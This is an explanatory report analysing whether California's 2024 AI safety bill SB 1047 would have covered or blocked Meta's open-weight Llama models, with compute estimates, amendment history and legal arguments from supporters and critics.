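# Would California's SB 1047 have stopped Meta from releasing its Llama models?

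## What was SB 1047, and who said it would stop Llama?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on companies training the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote it. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Much of the argument concerned Meta, which publishes its Llama models for anyone to download. Opponents said the bill would end such releases, and Wiener denied it.

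### Llama and open weights

A language model is mostly a long list of numbers. Training starts with random values and gradually adjusts them until the model predicts the next word of a text well. These final numbers are called the model's weights. Running the model requires the weights and a short program. In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, Jeremy Howard (2024), head of the research lab Answer.AI, points out that this program has fewer than 300 lines for Llama 3 70B, which Meta published in 2024.

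An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. Most people in the 2024 debate called such models "open source". At that time, OpenAI kept the weights of its main models private and sold access to the models.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot take them back, and anyone can fine-tune the model by training it further on new data to change its behavior. This takes little compute. Howard cites a modified version of the Chinese model Qwen 2 72B, whose fine-tuning took about 0.03% of the original's training time. The original called Taiwan an inseparable part of China, and the modified version called it a sovereign state. The same technique can stop a model from refusing to help with a cyberattack or a bomb, so open release conflicts with any law that holds developers responsible for catastrophic misuse.

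Llama is Meta's family of open-weight language models. Users had downloaded it more than 300 million times by August 2024, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). In July Meta had added Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. An Understanding AI article from the same month, *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, described it as a bit weaker than the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but by far the most powerful open-weight model up to then.

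Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay alongside Llama 3.1 to explain why the company gives away models that cost millions of dollars to train. Part of his argument was commercial. Meta had released its server, network and data center designs through the Open Compute Project, and it saved billions of dollars because suppliers standardized on them. It had gained, too, from what outsiders built around its free programming tools, such as PyTorch, which researchers use to build neural networks. Zuckerberg also argued that open models would give more people access to AI, keep power from being concentrated in a few companies, and spread the technology more evenly and safely. Many startups build on Meta's models because they cannot afford to train their own, which partly explains why investors in startups fought the bill as hard as Meta did.

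### What the bill required, and what became of it

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) put its main duties on the developer of a "covered model", meaning anyone who trained a model above set thresholds for computing power and cost, or who spent heavily on fine-tuning a covered model. Before training, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut down every copy under its control, and write a safety protocol and publish a redacted version. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The developer could not release the model if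 an unreasonable risk of such a harm remained. From 2026, it would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The state's attorney general could sue over violations.

Wiener circulated an outline in September 2023 and introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The Senate passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. Lawmakers then amended it repeatedly in the Assembly, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists versions dated 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August. The changes narrowed the range of models covered and, in August, replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one of "reasonable care". The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 to 16 and the Senate approved it the next day by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Anyone who criticized the bill in June was therefore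 criticizing a different text from the one that reached the governor. Understanding AI observed in July that some objections concerned provisions Wiener had already removed.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His main complaint to the Senate, in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), was that the bill singled out models by their cost and size. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, and that it held large systems to stringent standards even for basic tasks. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules with a firmer empirical basis. He worried in general terms about curtailing innovation, but his message mentions neither Llama nor open source, so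 the veto cannot count as an official finding that the bill would have stopped open releases. Andrew Ng, a machine learning pioneer and one of the bill's best-known opponents, nonetheless celebrated the veto as *A victory for innovation and open source*.

### Who said it would stop open releases

Meta's own claim was fairly restrained. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, sent Wiener a five-page letter in June 2024, when the current text of the bill was probably the 5 June or 20 June version. He complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, and of safety tests for which no benchmarks yet existed. According to The Markup, he argued that the bill would discourage the release of open models like Llama. The reason was that developers could be "on the hook"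 for what other people did with their models, as Government Technology summarized Meta's position. Meta was lobbying against the bill and had every reason to describe its effects as grave, so it is significant that Sherman reportedly claimed only that it would discourage releases.

Wiener answered the letter the same day, saying, "It doesn't cover startups. It doesn't ban open sourcing." On liability, Nathan Calvin, senior counsel at the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which sponsored the bill, told Government Technology that a company that imposes such a severe risk on the public without good justification "should be prepared to take responsibility for the consequences".

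Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, went much further than Sherman. On 12 July, when the 3 July text was already public, he wrote on X that the bill "would essentially kill open source AI"; *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* (Hetzner, 2024) reproduces the post. LeCun gave no argument of his own in the post and did not mention Llama. He was recommending a piece by Ng. In a different article, *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Ng called the bill an attack on open source, and he said at a public event in July that he would struggle to know how to comply with it. LeCun still opposed the bill in September, after the final text had passed. By then his objection, as reported in VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown*, was that the bill's supporters overestimated how fast AI would advance.

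Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, used equally strong language on 19 June, when the 5 June text was current. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) said that open source AI research in the United States would be "completely crushed due to the legal risks". He argued that developers would have to prove that nobody could use their models for certain hazardous purposes, which he called an impossible standard. He said they would also be held responsible for models that someone else had altered, as if a carmaker had to pay for accidents in cars that drivers had modified. Midha mentioned Facebook's published weights as something startups build on, but he did not say that the bill applied to those weights.

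On 1 July 2024, Wiener replied to the firm in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, an open letter also addressed to the startup incubator Y Combinator. He wrote that the claim that the bill would effectively ban open source releases was false, since developers needed no license or permission to release a model, and no publicly released model was large enough to fall under the bill. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) later listed the idea that developers had to "prove" their models safe as one of the opponents' misreadings.

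Howard made the most detailed argument, and it was conditional. His essay of 17 June, also written under the 5 June text, names Llama 3 70B as one of the strongest open models in the world and notes that its maker is Californian. Howard thought the bill as drafted would cover almost no large models. It defined an AI model as a system whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments, and he argued that a freshly trained language model only predicts missing words. But he warned that if a court or the legislature closed that gap, developers would have to show before release that a model could not cause harm. He thought no developer could show this, because a general-purpose model can serve almost any purpose and anyone can alter a published one in a few hours. The bill would then "entirely block all large open source model development", and companies like Meta would have to move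 their work out of state.

That last step was probably mistaken. In his letter of 1 July, Wiener said that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. If so, moving would not have helped Meta escape the problem Howard described, supposing that problem was real. Howard (2024) had made a qualification that matters more for Llama in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, a submission dated 29 April, before the Senate vote. He wrote that liability for general-purpose models would mean they could not be created "except by big businesses with well funded legal teams", and Meta is such a business.

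Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Wiener on 7 August, when the 3 July text was still current. Her letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, set out a causal chain. Small companies can use advanced models because bigger companies make them available; the bill would hold the original developer liable when someone downstream misused a model; and "the natural response from developers will be to stop releasing open-source models." She added that no entrepreneur would build on a model that its developer could switch off at any moment. She also feared that companies might withhold models from California altogether, and here she pointed to Meta, which had just declined to release its advanced multimodal models in Europe because of the rules there. (A multimodal model handles images or sound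 as well as text.)

Wiener replied four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He corrected her on the off switch, explaining that a developer had to be able to shut down only the models in its own possession, and that this duty ended once it had published the weights. He did not directly answer her main point, that liability for other people's misuse would lead developers to stop publishing, except to describe the bill's requirements as modest.

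Other open-source groups objected more mildly. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which build or distribute open software and models, wrote to Wiener on 8 August that they supported the aim of responsible development and wanted changes so that the bill would not harm their community.

Nobody of note seems to have said outright that the bill would have made an existing Llama release illegal. The named critics spoke of future models or of open source in general. A coalition of opponents conceded in June, in the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), that the bill "would not ban any existing open-source model", though they thought it would gradually phase out open models close to the frontier. Two objections to early drafts came closest to calling Meta's published weights unlawful, but neither went that far. Howard's April submission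 said the definition of a covered model was broad enough to include many open models of minimal risk. From the New World's *Block SB 1047* attacked a clause, which Wiener later deleted, that extended the bill to models with "similar or greater performance" compared with those above its computing threshold.

### Three separate claims

"SB 1047 would have stopped Llama" can mean at least three things, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

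The claim that SB 1047 would have stopped Llama can mean that the bill covered the Llama models Meta had already released. Whether it did depends on how much computing power and money went into each model and on the thresholds the bill set.

It can also mean that the bill barred developers from publishing the weights of a covered model. Howard's conditional argument leads to this conclusion and LeCun's word "kill" suggests it, but Wiener flatly denied it in his reply to Meta. Whether the bill did so depends on its wording, especially on what it required of developers who know that strangers will modify their models.

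It can also mean that Meta would have been free to publish but would have chosen not to, as Sherman and Lofgren predicted. Understanding AI reasoned that when a law has several possible readings and some carry millions of dollars in liability, a careful lawyer advises caution, which for Meta would have meant not releasing its largest models. Wiener's assurance that the bill did not ban open sourcing doesn't contradict this prediction, because a company can decide against doing something the law allows.

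## Would the bill have covered any Llama model?

Under the bill's final text, no Llama model Meta has released would have been covered. The largest, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained with less than 40% of the bill's threshold for computing power, and the two Llama 4 models that followed were trained with less than 5%. The critics had a better case about future models, because by 2025 Meta was training on enough chips to pass the threshold in about three months.

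### The test for a covered model

Under section 22602(e) of the final text, SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and that computing power cost more than $100 million. Researchers call the total number of operations the model's training compute.

Under the bill, developers would have had to calculate training cost using the average market price of renting the compute from a cloud provider when training began. Their own estimate would have been accepted if it was reasonable. Meta's actual spending on data centers, salaries and data would not have counted.

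The $100 million floor applied to the cost of training one model, not the money a company had raised. A startup that raised $150 million and spent $60 million on compute to train a model would not have been covered. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) overlooked this in a letter to Wiener of 2 August, which argued that the floor would not protect startups because many of them, including several the firm had funded, had raised well over $100 million to train their models.

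### Llama 3.1 405B

Anyone can estimate a language model's training compute from its number of parameters and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it processed in training. Running the model on one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, so the total is roughly six operations per parameter per token. Meta reported 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens in its technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

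6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Meta and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute used to train large models, also give this figure. That is 38% of the threshold.

Epoch AI's estimate agrees, but it uses the same parameter and token counts, so it adds little independent evidence. The running time of Meta's chips is a better check. Meta's model card *Llama 3.1 8B*, which covers the whole Llama 3.1 family, lists 30.84 million hours of training on Nvidia H100 chips for the 405B model. To reach 10^26 operations in that time, each chip would have had to average about 900 trillion operations a second. Meta reported 390 trillion for a later model, even with a faster number format.

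The calculation leaves out the fine-tuning that Meta did before release. Fine-tuning would have needed 1.6 times as much compute as the main training run to put the model over the compute threshold, and Meta described its fine-tuning process as relatively simple.

The cost is harder to determine because cloud prices differ between providers and contracts. Training would have cost $62 million at $2 per chip-hour, $93 million at $3, and $123 million at $4. The total exceeds $100 million at any price above about $3.24 per chip-hour, so people could reasonably disagree about whether the model met the cost condition. This disagreement doesn't affect whether the model was covered, because the final text did not cover a model below 10^26 operations, whatever it cost.

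### Llama 4 and Behemoth

In April 2025 Meta released two models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, and announced a much larger one, Behemoth, which was still in training. All three use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the model's parameters. Maverick has 400 billion parameters, but only 17 billion are active for any one token, according to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). The bill counted operations, so the calculation should use the active parameters.

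The token counts and chip-hours below for Scout and Maverick are Meta's figures, as reproduced on Microsoft's catalog page *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*. Meta gave no chip-hours for Behemoth, but its training would have taken about 37 million chip-hours at the reported 390 trillion operations a second per chip.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Share of 10^26 | Cost at $2 to $4 per chip-hour |
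|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% | $62–123 million |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10^24 | 4% | $10–20 million |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 2% | $5–10 million |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 288 billion | 30 trillion | 5.2 × 10^25 | 52% | $74–148 million |

Scout and Maverick fall far short of both conditions. Meta trained Maverick partly on the outputs of the larger Behemoth model, a technique called distillation. Even if Behemoth's compute counted toward Maverick's, the total would be below the bill's threshold, since all three Llama 4 models together come to about 5.8 × 10^25 operations.

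Behemoth's status is less certain because Meta said only that it trained the model on "more than 30 trillion tokens". Reaching the threshold would have taken about 58 trillion. Epoch AI's preliminary estimate was also 5.2 × 10^25. Meta never released Behemoth. The technical notes *Llama 4* attribute this to poor performance, and *Meta Superintelligence* (2025), by the research firm SemiAnalysis, calls the model an "epic fail".

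Nobody has reported a Llama model above 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 includes only two Llamas, Llama 3.1 405B and Behemoth. Meta's download page, *Llama 4 models*, lists Llama 4 as the latest version and offers only two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. The first model from any company to pass 10^26 was probably Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch AI estimates its compute at 4.6 × 10^26 operations, twelve times that of Llama 3.1 405B.

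### The fine-tuning threshold

The bill set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. A company that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. The compute requirement was harder to meet than the cost requirement, because 3 × 10^25 operations would take about 24 million chip-hours at the efficiency of Llama 3.1's training, or about $49 million at $2 an hour.

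Andreessen Horowitz used this lower number to argue that the bill already covered existing models. In its letter of 2 August, the firm quoted the fine-tuning clause and wrote that at least three models exceeded its threshold. A footnote listed them as Llama 3.1 405B, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4. The firm expected the number of covered models to at least triple within a year.

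The clause that the firm quoted applies to a model made "by fine-tuning a covered model". Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B from scratch, so the model would have had to reach the 10^26-operation threshold to be covered, and it did not. No one could have crossed the fine-tuning threshold in August 2024 either, because there was no known covered model to fine-tune. The number of covered models was therefore probably zero at that date. GPT-4 may not have reached even the lower, fine-tuning threshold, since Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 operations, though with low precision.

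The letter also claimed, more broadly, that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. But the bill defined developers as only those who trained a covered model or whose fine-tuning exceeded the threshold. A startup that adapted a covered Llama model on an ordinary budget would not have become a developer.

The threshold did create a difficulty for Meta, however, which the Assembly's privacy committee noticed in June. The committee wrote in its analysis of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, that the original developer stayed responsible for a model until someone else had fine-tuned it with nearly a third of the original compute. Yet OpenAI had reported that its models start to behave differently after 50 to 100 training examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. Fine-tuning a model the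 size of Llama 3.1 405B on that many tokens takes about 5 × 10^17 operations, or about one 60-millionth of the threshold. If a Llama model had been covered, Meta would have remained responsible for practically every altered version of it.

### How a later Llama could have qualified

Early critics were responding to a broader version of the bill. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March version, the bill also covered any model that could be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. That version set no minimum training cost. In the version that the Senate passed in May, the standard for "similar or greater performance" was a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, Understanding AI reported. Because developers get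 more out of the same compute every year, that fixed standard would have covered smaller and smaller training runs.

Llama 4 suggests that could have happened quickly. Maverick took about a seventeenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, yet its base version scored higher on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge (85.5 against 85.2), and on a set of mathematics problems (61.2 against 53.5). With a few more such gains, Meta might have matched a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024 using a small fraction of the compute, and the May text would then have covered the new model.

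The bill probably would not have covered Llama 3.1 405B. In two Epoch AI tests of how well benchmark scores reveal a model's training compute, the estimates for the 405B model were 2.6 × 10^25 and 4.6 × 10^25 operations, well below the bill's threshold of 10^26. However, the same method overestimated the training compute of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 about threefold. A developer near the threshold would have had trouble telling whether a model exceeded it.

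Wiener dropped the performance clause and added the $100 million floor when the bill moved to the Assembly. Both changes were in place by the 18 June committee hearing, so this objection does not apply to the final text.

Growth in training compute affects whether the final text would have covered a Llama model. Andreessen Horowitz cited an Epoch AI estimate that the compute used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year, and Epoch AI later estimated 4.6-fold for the largest runs. In June 2024 the Assembly committee said the most advanced models used roughly a tenth of the threshold. Five weeks later Meta released a model that used almost four tenths of it. At 4.1-fold annual growth, Meta's next flagship would have passed the 10^26 threshold about eight months later, in the spring of 2025.

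Llama 4 arrived that spring, and Behemoth used only about 37% more compute than its predecessor. Meta could have used more. According to *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the company had promised and then canceled a training run on 100,000 H100 chips, which should have been enough to train a model with about 3 × 10^26 operations. Even the 32,000 chips that Meta used for Behemoth would have reached 10^26 in about three months at their reported speed. That run would have taken 71 million chip-hours, or $142 million at $2 an hour, which would also have met the cost condition. Understanding AI was therefore right to warn in July 2024 that the next generation of Llama could easily be covered, although it wasn't in the end because Meta trained a smaller model than it could have.

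California's Government Operations Agency could also have changed the compute threshold. It was to issue regulations updating both the 10^26 figure and the fine-tuning figure by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Under the final text, the agency had to consider how much compute had gone into models identified as likely to cause critical harm, any similar federal thresholds, and the views of industry and the open-source community. A nine-member board, with one seat reserved for that community, had to approve the regulations. Andreessen Horowitz's complaint that the process had no guardrails was an overstatement in August and was less true of the final text.

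The threshold could have moved in either direction. The Assembly committee thought a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be dangerous, and noted that the European Union had set its own threshold at that level. It also thought models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be harmless, in which case a higher threshold would spare the regulator pointless work.

If the agency had adopted the European figure, Llama 3.1 405B would have met the compute condition. Its coverage would then have depended on cloud prices when training began, because the $100 million cost floor would still have applied. Only the legislature could change that floor, apart from an annual adjustment for inflation. The model would have been exempt at $2 per chip-hour but covered at $4. Scout and Maverick would have been exempt at any plausible price.

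The floor also meant that the bill would loosen as computing got cheaper. Understanding AI estimated that 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million in mid-2024, so at first the two conditions would have excluded much the same models. At the speed Meta reported for Behemoth, 10^26 operations would cost $100 million if a chip-hour cost about $1.40. At $1 per chip-hour, Meta could have trained a model with 1.4 × 10^26 operations and still spent less than $100 million. The article suggested that AI companies might never want to spend more than that on a single model, in which case the bill would have had no effect.

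Falling chip prices would have kept mid-sized open models out of the bill for years, but probably not the largest models. Epoch AI found that spending on hardware for the biggest training runs had been growing about threefold a year, so most of the growth in compute came from larger budgets and less from cheaper chips. A Llama built to compete with the best models from OpenAI or Google would probably have crossed both the bill's compute and cost thresholds.

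## Could Meta have lawfully released the weights of a covered Llama?

Meta could have lawfully released the weights of a covered Llama unless the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill's final text applied the same standard to publishing a model's weights as to selling access to it, and no official had to approve a release. But Meta would have had to take into account that others could remove the model's safeguards once its weights were public. For a model with dangerous abilities, this risk could have made an open release unlawful even if a closed one was allowed.

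### What Meta would have had to do

Suppose Meta had planned a Llama that took 2 × 10^26 operations and $200 million of computing power to train. Both figures are twice the bill's thresholds, so section 22603 of its final text would have applied before training began.

By the time it released the weights, Meta would have needed a safety protocol that included a procedure for testing both the model and its derivatives, meaning copies and altered versions. The protocol also had to explain how the tests dealt with "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include fine-tuning the model, connecting it to tools, and removing its safeguards. Even if the finished Llama refused to help with a cyberattack, Meta would have had to find out what the model could do once someone had trained the refusals away.

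Meta would have had to keep records of its pre-release tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It would also have had to put safeguards in place and take reasonable care to ensure that any harm could be traced back to the model.

Ben Brooks, head of public policy at the image-model company Stability AI, thought open developers could not meet this last duty. He compared it to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write (Brooks 2024, *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*). The comparison overstates the duty, which required only reasonable care "to the extent reasonably possible". But the bill gave no example of what would have been enough for a model running on other people's computers.

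Within 30 days of release, Meta would have had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, and another every year after that. It would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours of learning of them and publish a redacted version of each year's audit report. Nathan Calvin, who helped shape the bill for one of its sponsors, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in August 2024 that compliance would probably cost a single-digit percentage of the training cost. For this Llama, that would be between $2 million and $18 million.

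### The "kill switch"

In one of the best-known claims against the bill, Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, argued that requiring developers to be able to shut a model down would kill open-source AI, because they cannot control a model after releasing it. Lofgren raised a similar fear in her letter to Wiener.

The definition of a "full shutdown" changed several times:

| Version | What the developer had to be able to stop |
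|---|---|
| 5 June | The model and its copies on computers in the custody, control or possession of the developer or a computing cluster's operator, with an exemption for models under a standard open license |
| 20 June and 3 July | Training; "a covered model"; all derivatives "controlled by a developer" |
| Final text | Training; a covered model "controlled by a developer"; all derivatives "controlled by a developer" |

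The exemption in the 5 June text was a response to open-source developers, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. The next version dropped the exemption and introduced an ambiguity, because the words "a covered model", taken alone, could include a Llama on a stranger's laptop. But the same text classed an unmodified copy as a derivative, and it required the developer to be able to shut down derivatives only if it controlled them.

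Li was responding to this ambiguous version. Calvin called her claim false, while Brookings was less sure that she had misrepresented the bill. The lawmakers' intention is clearer. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) said that the models open-source users downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The law firm Orrick (2024) also wrote that the July bill let courts order the shutdown or deletion only of models that developers controlled.

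The August amendments added the missing words, so the claim is wrong about the final text. Meta would not have needed a way to disable a published Llama. A separate rule required cloud companies to be able to cut off customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, but few people running a downloaded Llama would have needed anywhere near that much.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and supported the bill, argued in *Guide to SB 1047* (2024) that, contrary to what critics said, the bill favored open models by exempting them from an important safety rule. Nobody could recall a published model that turned out to be dangerous, and the bill did not treat this as a failure by the developer to shut it down.

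### The one outright ban

Section 22603(c) prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. This was the only provision that could have made publishing the weights unlawful in itself. It also applied to closed models.

The June version banned release if there was an unreasonable risk that a model "can cause or enable" such a harm. The final text changed this to "will cause or materially enable". The new wording made it harder to argue that a dangerous ability was enough to bar release regardless of how likely anyone was to use it or how much the model would help them.

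The final text also excluded several kinds of harm, including harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in public sources other than covered models. Meta would therefore not have broken the law merely because its Llama repeated instructions already on the open web. The exclusion might also have applied to information available from an older, uncovered Llama. However, it applied only to information, so it would not have helped Meta if a Llama carried out a cyberattack itself.

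Another exclusion would have protected Meta if someone combined Llama with other software and Llama did not materially contribute to that software's ability to do harm. The bill also excluded harm that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable. According to the supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often ask whether the attacker could have caused the same harm without the developer's help.

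These exclusions answer part of the objection from Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face. Their letter of 8 August compared open models to word processors, arguing that the developer of a word processor cannot give reasonable assurance that nobody will use it to draft a ransom note. But a ransom note is not a critical harm, and a criminal can write one without a word processor. The comparison works better for a model that substantially helps an attacker do something they could not otherwise do, and whose developer still cannot control how people use it.

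### Who would answer for a modified Llama?

According to Brookings, a determined person could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. This was the basis of the most serious legal objection to the bill. Timothy Lee wrote in Understanding AI that Meta probably could not stop anyone from removing the safeguards, yet the bill could require it to certify that the altered versions were safe. He suggested that Meta might be able to comply only by not releasing the weights.

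The bill's supporters agreed that Meta would remain responsible for cheap modifications. Their summary defines a derivative as any copy or modified version of a covered model, and Mowshowitz wrote that fine-tunes costing less than $10 million were the original developer's responsibility.

Under section 22602(f)(3) of the final text, a fine-tuned copy is a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and its cost "exceeds ten million dollars". Read literally, the clause excludes almost every fine-tuned Llama that anyone would make, including one that cost $2.50 to fine-tune. It covers only projects costing between $10 million and roughly $49 million, the most that fine-tuning within the compute limit would cost at $2 per chip-hour.

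This looks like a drafting mistake. The June version of the clause had no cost condition, so it included cheap fine-tunes. In August, lawmakers added a $10 million minimum to the test for when a fine-tuner becomes a developer. They also added it to the definition of a derivative, where it has nearly the opposite effect from what the supporters described. Neither the supporters' summary nor Mowshowitz's long guide mentions the discrepancy.

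Meta could not safely have relied on the mistake. A Llama with $2.50 of extra training would still be above both of the bill's main thresholds, so a court could have treated it as a covered model itself. The testing rules also addressed post-training modifications without setting a minimum cost. If Meta had published a model knowing that people could easily make it dangerous, a court could have found that the original release materially enabled the harm, whatever the legal status of the altered copy.

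Kevin Werbach, a professor of legal studies at the Wharton School, read the bill more generously. In *SB 1047* (2024), he wrote that Meta would be responsible for safety practices on a covered Llama 4 "but not for versions run by others". He based this on the limits on the shutdown requirement, quoting an earlier version of the bill. In the final text, the phrase "controlled by the developer" limits the duties on shutdown, cybersecurity for derivatives, and incident reporting, but not the ban on release or the duties to test derivatives and take reasonable care to safeguard them. Werbach was therefore probably wrong about versions run by others.

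Some critics made the opposite mistake. In his article on the bill, Andrew Ng quoted a duty to prevent unsafe modifications of "the covered model and all covered model derivatives", but replaced the next words, "controlled by the developer", with an ellipsis. Because of those words, Meta would not have had to provide cybersecurity for derivatives on other people's machines. Brooks made a similar objection without mentioning this limit.

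Meta also could not have used Llama's license to shift its liability to users. SB 1047's final text would have voided any contract term that shifted liability under the bill to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products.

### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

Until August, a developer's protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that neither the model nor its derivatives would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to identify specific tests and test results that would be sufficient for that assurance. The bill did not define the term beyond saying that it did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face complained that this was open-ended, and thought developers might be unable to certify such outcomes responsibly, especially for derivatives.

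The final text instead required the developer to take reasonable care, which shifted the test from how confident Meta could be about the result to how it behaved. Brookings thought reasonable assurance had probably been the stricter standard, but noted that courts have hundreds of years of precedents on reasonable care. It expected the change to make the bill less rigorous about safety and more predictable in court.

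The amendment therefore resolved much of the three organizations' complaint about certification. It also weakened Lee's argument, which he based on the July text, because Meta would no longer have had to assure that every altered Llama was safe. Meta would have had to assess, in its annual statement, the risk that its protocol might fail to prevent a critical harm, and that requirement would make little sense if the law demanded a guarantee.

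In deciding whether Meta had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered:

- the quality of its safety protocol
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol
- whether the protocol was worse than, similar to or better than those of companies with comparably powerful models
- how rigorously it had investigated, documented and managed the risks.

The bill called these factors "relevant but not conclusive". The comparison with other companies might have been awkward for Meta, since most of its closest competitors kept their weights private. Those competitors could watch for misuse and withdraw access, and a plaintiff could have asked why Meta had given up both protections. Meta could have replied that a court should compare it with other companies that published their weights.

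Ng objected mainly to this kind of uncertainty. He imagined a developer who releases a model with safeguards that seem reasonable at the time. A few years later, after opinions about AI have changed, an aggressive prosecutor persuades a jury that they were not reasonable. He also objected that developers had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and that a new Frontier Model Division could set standards and charge fees. The August amendments removed both the perjury provision and the division. The bill's supporters pointed out that the final text contained no criminal penalties.

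A jury could still have had to decide whether Meta had taken reasonable care. Werbach argued that the flexibility of this standard suits a field without clear rules, because a developer does not have to guarantee safety or take every conceivable precaution, only do what one would expect of a normal organization facing the same risks. This is a fair answer to the claim that compliance was impossible, but not to Ng's complaint that a developer could not know in advance whether it had complied. The listed factors would have helped, since a jury could have examined a protocol and test records from before the release, but Meta still would not have known beforehand which tests were sufficient.

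The ban in section 22603(c) depends on whether an unreasonable risk exists and does not mention reasonable care. Read strictly, it could apply to a company that tested carefully but missed a danger. Calvin said the bill did not impose strict liability, meaning liability regardless of fault. A court would probably have read the ban together with the duties of care around it, but the drafters could have made that explicit.

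### What a violation would have cost

The attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training if a violation harmed people or property or created an imminent threat to public safety. For the $200 million Llama, that would have been up to $20 million. The maximum for a later violation would have been 30%, or $60 million. These penalties would have applied only to harms or threats occurring from 2026 onward.

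Damages could have been much larger than the penalties. If a cyberattack had caused $500 million of damage and a court had held Meta liable for all of it, the compensation would have been 25 times the maximum penalty for a first violation. The court could also have awarded punitive damages and legal fees.

The final text did not require a critical harm to have happened or be imminent before the attorney general could seek an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. It did attach a condition of that kind to the large fines, and Brookings wrote that the condition applied to any suit by the attorney general. Mowshowitz also thought the state could seek an injunction before any harm occurred, although he expected courts to set a high bar. Timing would have been crucial for an open model, because an order issued before release could have kept the weights private, while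 a later one could have made Meta stop distributing them but not recalled the copies already downloaded.

### A Llama that failed its tests

Meta could lawfully have published the weights of the $200 million Llama if tests had shown that, even with its safeguards removed, the model gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. It would not have mattered much that the safeguards could be removed cheaply, because the model would have added little danger without them.

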